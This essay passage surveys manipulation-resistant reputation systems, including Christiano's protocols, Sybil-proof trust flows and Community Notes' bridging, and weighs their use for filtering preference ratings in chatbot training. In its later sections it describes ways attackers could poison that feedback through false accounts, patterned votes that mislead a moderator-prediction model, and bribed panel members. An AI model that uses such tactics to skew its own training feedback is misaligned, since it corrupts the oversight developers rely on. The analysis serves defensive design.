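Most people don't give enough feedback to find out for themselves which other accounts to trust. They could learn faster by pooling their experience, but then they would have to know whose experience to include. Paul Christiano, who was also writing about approval-directed agents in those years, addressed this problem in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014). The paper considers a community of N accounts. In each round, the system decides whether one account should deal with another, or try something like a film or a restaurant. Users then report their payoffs, which lie between −ρ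 and ρ.

He compares what a group of honest users earns with what it would have earned if its members had known each other from the start and dealt only with each other. (For films and restaurants, the group also includes the ones that suit its members.) After T rounds, his protocol guarantees:

group's payoff ≥ that benchmark − O(ρ × ∛(NT²))

The O means "up to a constant factor". The guarantee holds simultaneously for every group that follows the protocol, and nobody has to tell the system which group is honest.

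The protocol gives every pair a probability of interacting, which starts at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm "joins" some pairs, which raises their probability, and "cuts" others, which lowers it. If every pair were at 0.8, for example, one possible adjustment would raise pairs inside some group to 0.85 and lower that group's pairs with outsiders to 0.6. This adjustment would clearly help if the group were earning much less than it could. Christiano proves that the algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed pattern of such adjustments, so no group can stay far below its benchmark for long.

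Let k = T/N, the number of rounds per account. The total shortfall is then at most of order ρNk^(2/3). If a share α of the accounts is honest, dividing by their number, αN, gives:

shortfall per honest user = O(ρk^(2/3) / α)

Eight times as many rounds produce only four times the shortfall, so the average loss per round falls. But every dishonest account adds to the total, which the honest users share. The bound for each honest user is twice what it would be with no dishonest accounts if half the accounts are honest, and 100 times as high if 1% are. Some loss is unavoidable, because honest users learn who is dishonest partly through bad experiences. Christiano proves that under any protocol, honest users may have to lose an amount of order ρ√k for each dishonest account.

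The growth can be much slower when feedback is richer. Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, considers users who choose between several sources of advice and afterwards learn how well every source would have done, not just the one they chose. When honest users are a minority, the part of the bound that depends on their share grows only with √(log(1/α)):

| Honest share of accounts | Factor in the 2014 bound, 1/α | Factor in the 2016 bound, √(ln(1/α)) |
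|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.1 |

The two columns measure different problems, so only the growth within each column is meaningful. Even the slower growth is sometimes unavoidable. If users form ten clusters with unrelated needs, each person has to find out which one they belong to, even if somebody has already sorted everyone else.

Because these guarantees hold for every group, Christiano's protocol could give each group nearly what it would have chosen for itself, even when groups have incompatible tastes, whereas one shared reward favours the majority's answer for everybody. Christiano's dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), explains that the theory has no built-in notion of honesty. The "honest" users could be any set of people whose tastes are similar enough that they benefit from sharing data. A ring of false accounts would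 also be a group, but recommendations made to those accounts would harm nobody else.

Christiano acknowledges that the 2014 protocol is a poor defence against mass fake accounts. Each fake account can add only a limited amount to the honest users' losses, but the protocol doesn't limit the number of accounts. It assumes "verifiable identities", but digital signatures are enough for this, and they show only that two messages came from the same account, not that two accounts belong to different people. One remedy he suggests is to have each new user pay a deposit that covers any damage they might do, and to refund it if all goes well. Like an entry fee, this could keep out poorer people.

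The protocol is also slow. In a game where players can do each other favours, Christiano estimated that each user might need tens of thousands of interactions before the guarantee became useful, although tighter mathematics might reduce this to hundreds. Few people have rated a chatbot's answers even hundreds of times, but the protocol might do better in practice than in its worst case.

The dissertation proposes using people's existing relationships to learn faster. In the simplest setting, the extra loss per user is of order √(k × the share of accounts that are manipulative). If the system knows who is friends with whom, it can replace that share with the share of honest users' friends who are manipulative, which is usually much smaller. If half of all accounts are manipulative but only 1% of honest users' friends are, the bound falls to about a seventh. Christiano considers this bound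 meaningful even when each user makes only one decision.

### Trust has to start somewhere

Friendships help because someone can easily make false accounts befriend each other but has more trouble getting honest people to befriend them. But friendships aren't much use to a system that treats every account alike. A reputation system is Sybilproof if nobody can gain reputation by creating false accounts, and Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, prove that no symmetric system is Sybilproof. Traupman explains that a symmetric rule gives the same reputations if the accounts swap names.

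An attacker can copy the whole network using false accounts, including its most respected member and everyone who vouches for that member. A symmetric rule gives the copy of that member the same reputation as the original, so the attacker now owns an account with a top reputation.

Cheng and Friedman also show that some asymmetric rules resist Sybil attacks. These rules measure reputation from the point of view of a particular account, for example by calculating how much trust can flow from it to others. Suppose the developer's own account trusts Bea with 10 units, and Bea trusts Max with 3. Max creates 1,000 false accounts and gives each 100 units. Any trust that reaches them must pass through Bea's link to Max, so none of them can have a reputation above 3, which Max already had.

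For ratings, the developer also has to limit the false accounts' combined influence. If the system calculates each reputation separately, all 1,000 accounts could have a reputation of 3 and cast 3,000 units of votes between them. In *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, Seuken and Parkes (2014) study this problem in networks where people share files or do other work for each other. Someone who has earned trust by doing real work can vouch for false accounts, and each of them can then take work from others without doing any in return. Seuken and Parkes prove, under fairly natural assumptions, that no system that passes trust on in full can prevent this. A system that passes trust on more weakly can prevent the worst attacks, but not all of them.

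A single flow shared by all accounts avoids the multiplication, because Max and his false accounts then share 3 units. Advogato, an older trust measure, calculates a flow from a trusted starting point. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) credits it with limiting how many malicious accounts a community can accept.

Even a shared limit may not be tight enough for ratings. Yu and colleagues point out that defences based on social networks can at best limit the number of false accounts to roughly the number of links between honest and malicious users. Suppose a site has 100,000 honest users with ten friends each, and 1% of them (1,000 people) vote on a typical item. An attacker who takes over 100 of their accounts gains about 1,000 links, enough to admit as many false voters as there are honest voters on that item.

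Starting from trusted accounts also leaves out honest people who have no connection to them. If a developer started with its own staff and let trust spread through their contacts, a farmer in rural Senegal might never have any influence.

### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, on the social network X, relies on a different kind of evidence. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Prost calls this bridging-based ranking. In outline, the system fits this formula to all the ratings:

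predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Nobody declares a viewpoint. The algorithm infers it from which notes a person likes. If one side loves a note and the other side hates it, the last term explains most of the ratings and the note gets little credit for helpfulness. Suppose 80% of raters are on the left:

| | Left-wing raters who find it helpful | Right-wing raters who find it helpful | Share of all raters | Average of the two sides |
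|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

P wins a plain vote, but Q wins under bridging. Another thousand left-wing accounts, real or fake, would raise P's share of the vote but not its average across the two sides. Bridging balances raters by how they have rated, whereas the sortition quotas balance them by the attributes they declare. An attacker could still have accounts rate like right-wing users for a few months and then support P. X also defends against this by controlling who has an account and filtering the raters.

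The evidence on its performance is mixed. When Allen, Desai and colleagues checked 205 public notes about COVID-19 vaccines in 2024, they judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. In the same year the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, found that 209 of 283 misleading posts about the US election displayed no accurate note to all users. The published notes seem to be reliable, at least on vaccines, but many posts that need one don't get it. One would expect this from a rule that requires opponents to agree, since they rarely do on divisive topics. Neither study tested how well the system withstands false accounts.

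Prost found a similar drawback when he simulated a reputation system for scientists. An author's score depended on the weakest of several signals, so inflating just one wasn't enough. Networks of false accounts lost rank once they grew beyond a small size, but the ranking of honest authors also reflected the quality of their work less accurately.

### What would carry over to AI training?

Christiano's dissertation mentions feedback that defines the goals of learning systems, which is a fair description of preference data. But most of this research concerns films, news stories and merchants, so applying it to training a chatbot takes some extrapolation.

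The closest precedent is a proposal for online forums. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, Christiano (2016) suggests that a trusted moderator judge a small number of comments while a machine-learning model uses everyone's votes to predict the moderator's decisions on the rest. A chatbot developer could similarly have a trusted panel rate a small random sample of answers, then learn which users' ratings help predict the panel's. Accounts that click at random would get almost no weight, and the developer would not need to verify anyone's identity.

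An attacker could try to train this system to misread votes. They might post rubbish that the moderator is sure to reject, and have 20 false accounts vote on it in a distinctive pattern, some for and some against. Once the model has learned that this pattern means rejection, the attacker can repeat it on a comment they want to suppress. Chatbot users can do something similar, because they write the prompts and can ask for as many easy cases as they like.

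The panel would also have to check many answers. Suppose users submit a million ratings and the panel rates 5,000 of the same answers, or 0.5%. An account that needs four successes, like the newcomer in Tara's example, would have to submit about 800 ratings on average before the panel had checked four of them. Most users would never submit that many, so nearly all the influence would go to the heaviest users, who may not be typical. The panel would also have to read users' private conversations, since a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person.

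A rating's effect on a reward model is harder to measure than its effect on a single prediction about Tara. A rating of one answer about chest pain may change the rewards for thousands of other medical answers. The Influence Limiter's bound wouldn't cover most of that change, because it counts only the immediate effect on the rated item. The developer could compare reward models trained with and without a suspicious group of accounts, but doing this for every account would take far too much computation.

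Christiano's guarantee for every group depends on making each decision for a single user. It can't hold for a model that gives everyone the same answer, because if group X does best with answer A and group Y with answer B, any shared answer will be much worse for one group than its best option. A developer could get closer to the guarantee by training separate reward models for different groups, or by personalising the assistant. False accounts would then mostly affect the answers they themselves receive. But personalisation would also make it easier for a model to target susceptible users.

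All of these methods need a reference, which may be Tara's later ratings, a trusted starting account, a moderator's decisions or agreement between two camps. They measure how useful each rater has been by that standard, so their results can't justify the standard itself. Suppose everyone on the trusted panel is from group X, 90% of whom prefer A. A system that counts each rating as a vote would treat most of group Y as a source of errors and reduce their influence to the starting allowance. A more sophisticated system might learn that when Y likes an answer, the panel usually doesn't. Members of Y would then keep their influence, but the system would use their ratings only to predict what X wants.

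In Coyne's terms, such a system suits raters who extend the designers' judgement, because the designers can be the panel. It also suits questions of fact if the panel knows the answer. It doesn't suit raters who are meant to have their own authority, since their influence depends on predicting the panel's opinion. If the developer wants the public to decide, the panel has to represent the public, and other users can only help predict the panel's verdicts.

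A small panel makes the identity problem easier, because a developer could interview its members, pay them and replace them regularly. But each member would be worth far more to an attacker than an ordinary account. If a panel of 300 split 51% to 49%, an attacker could reverse the result by bribing four members, and the system would then give more weight to every user who agreed with them.
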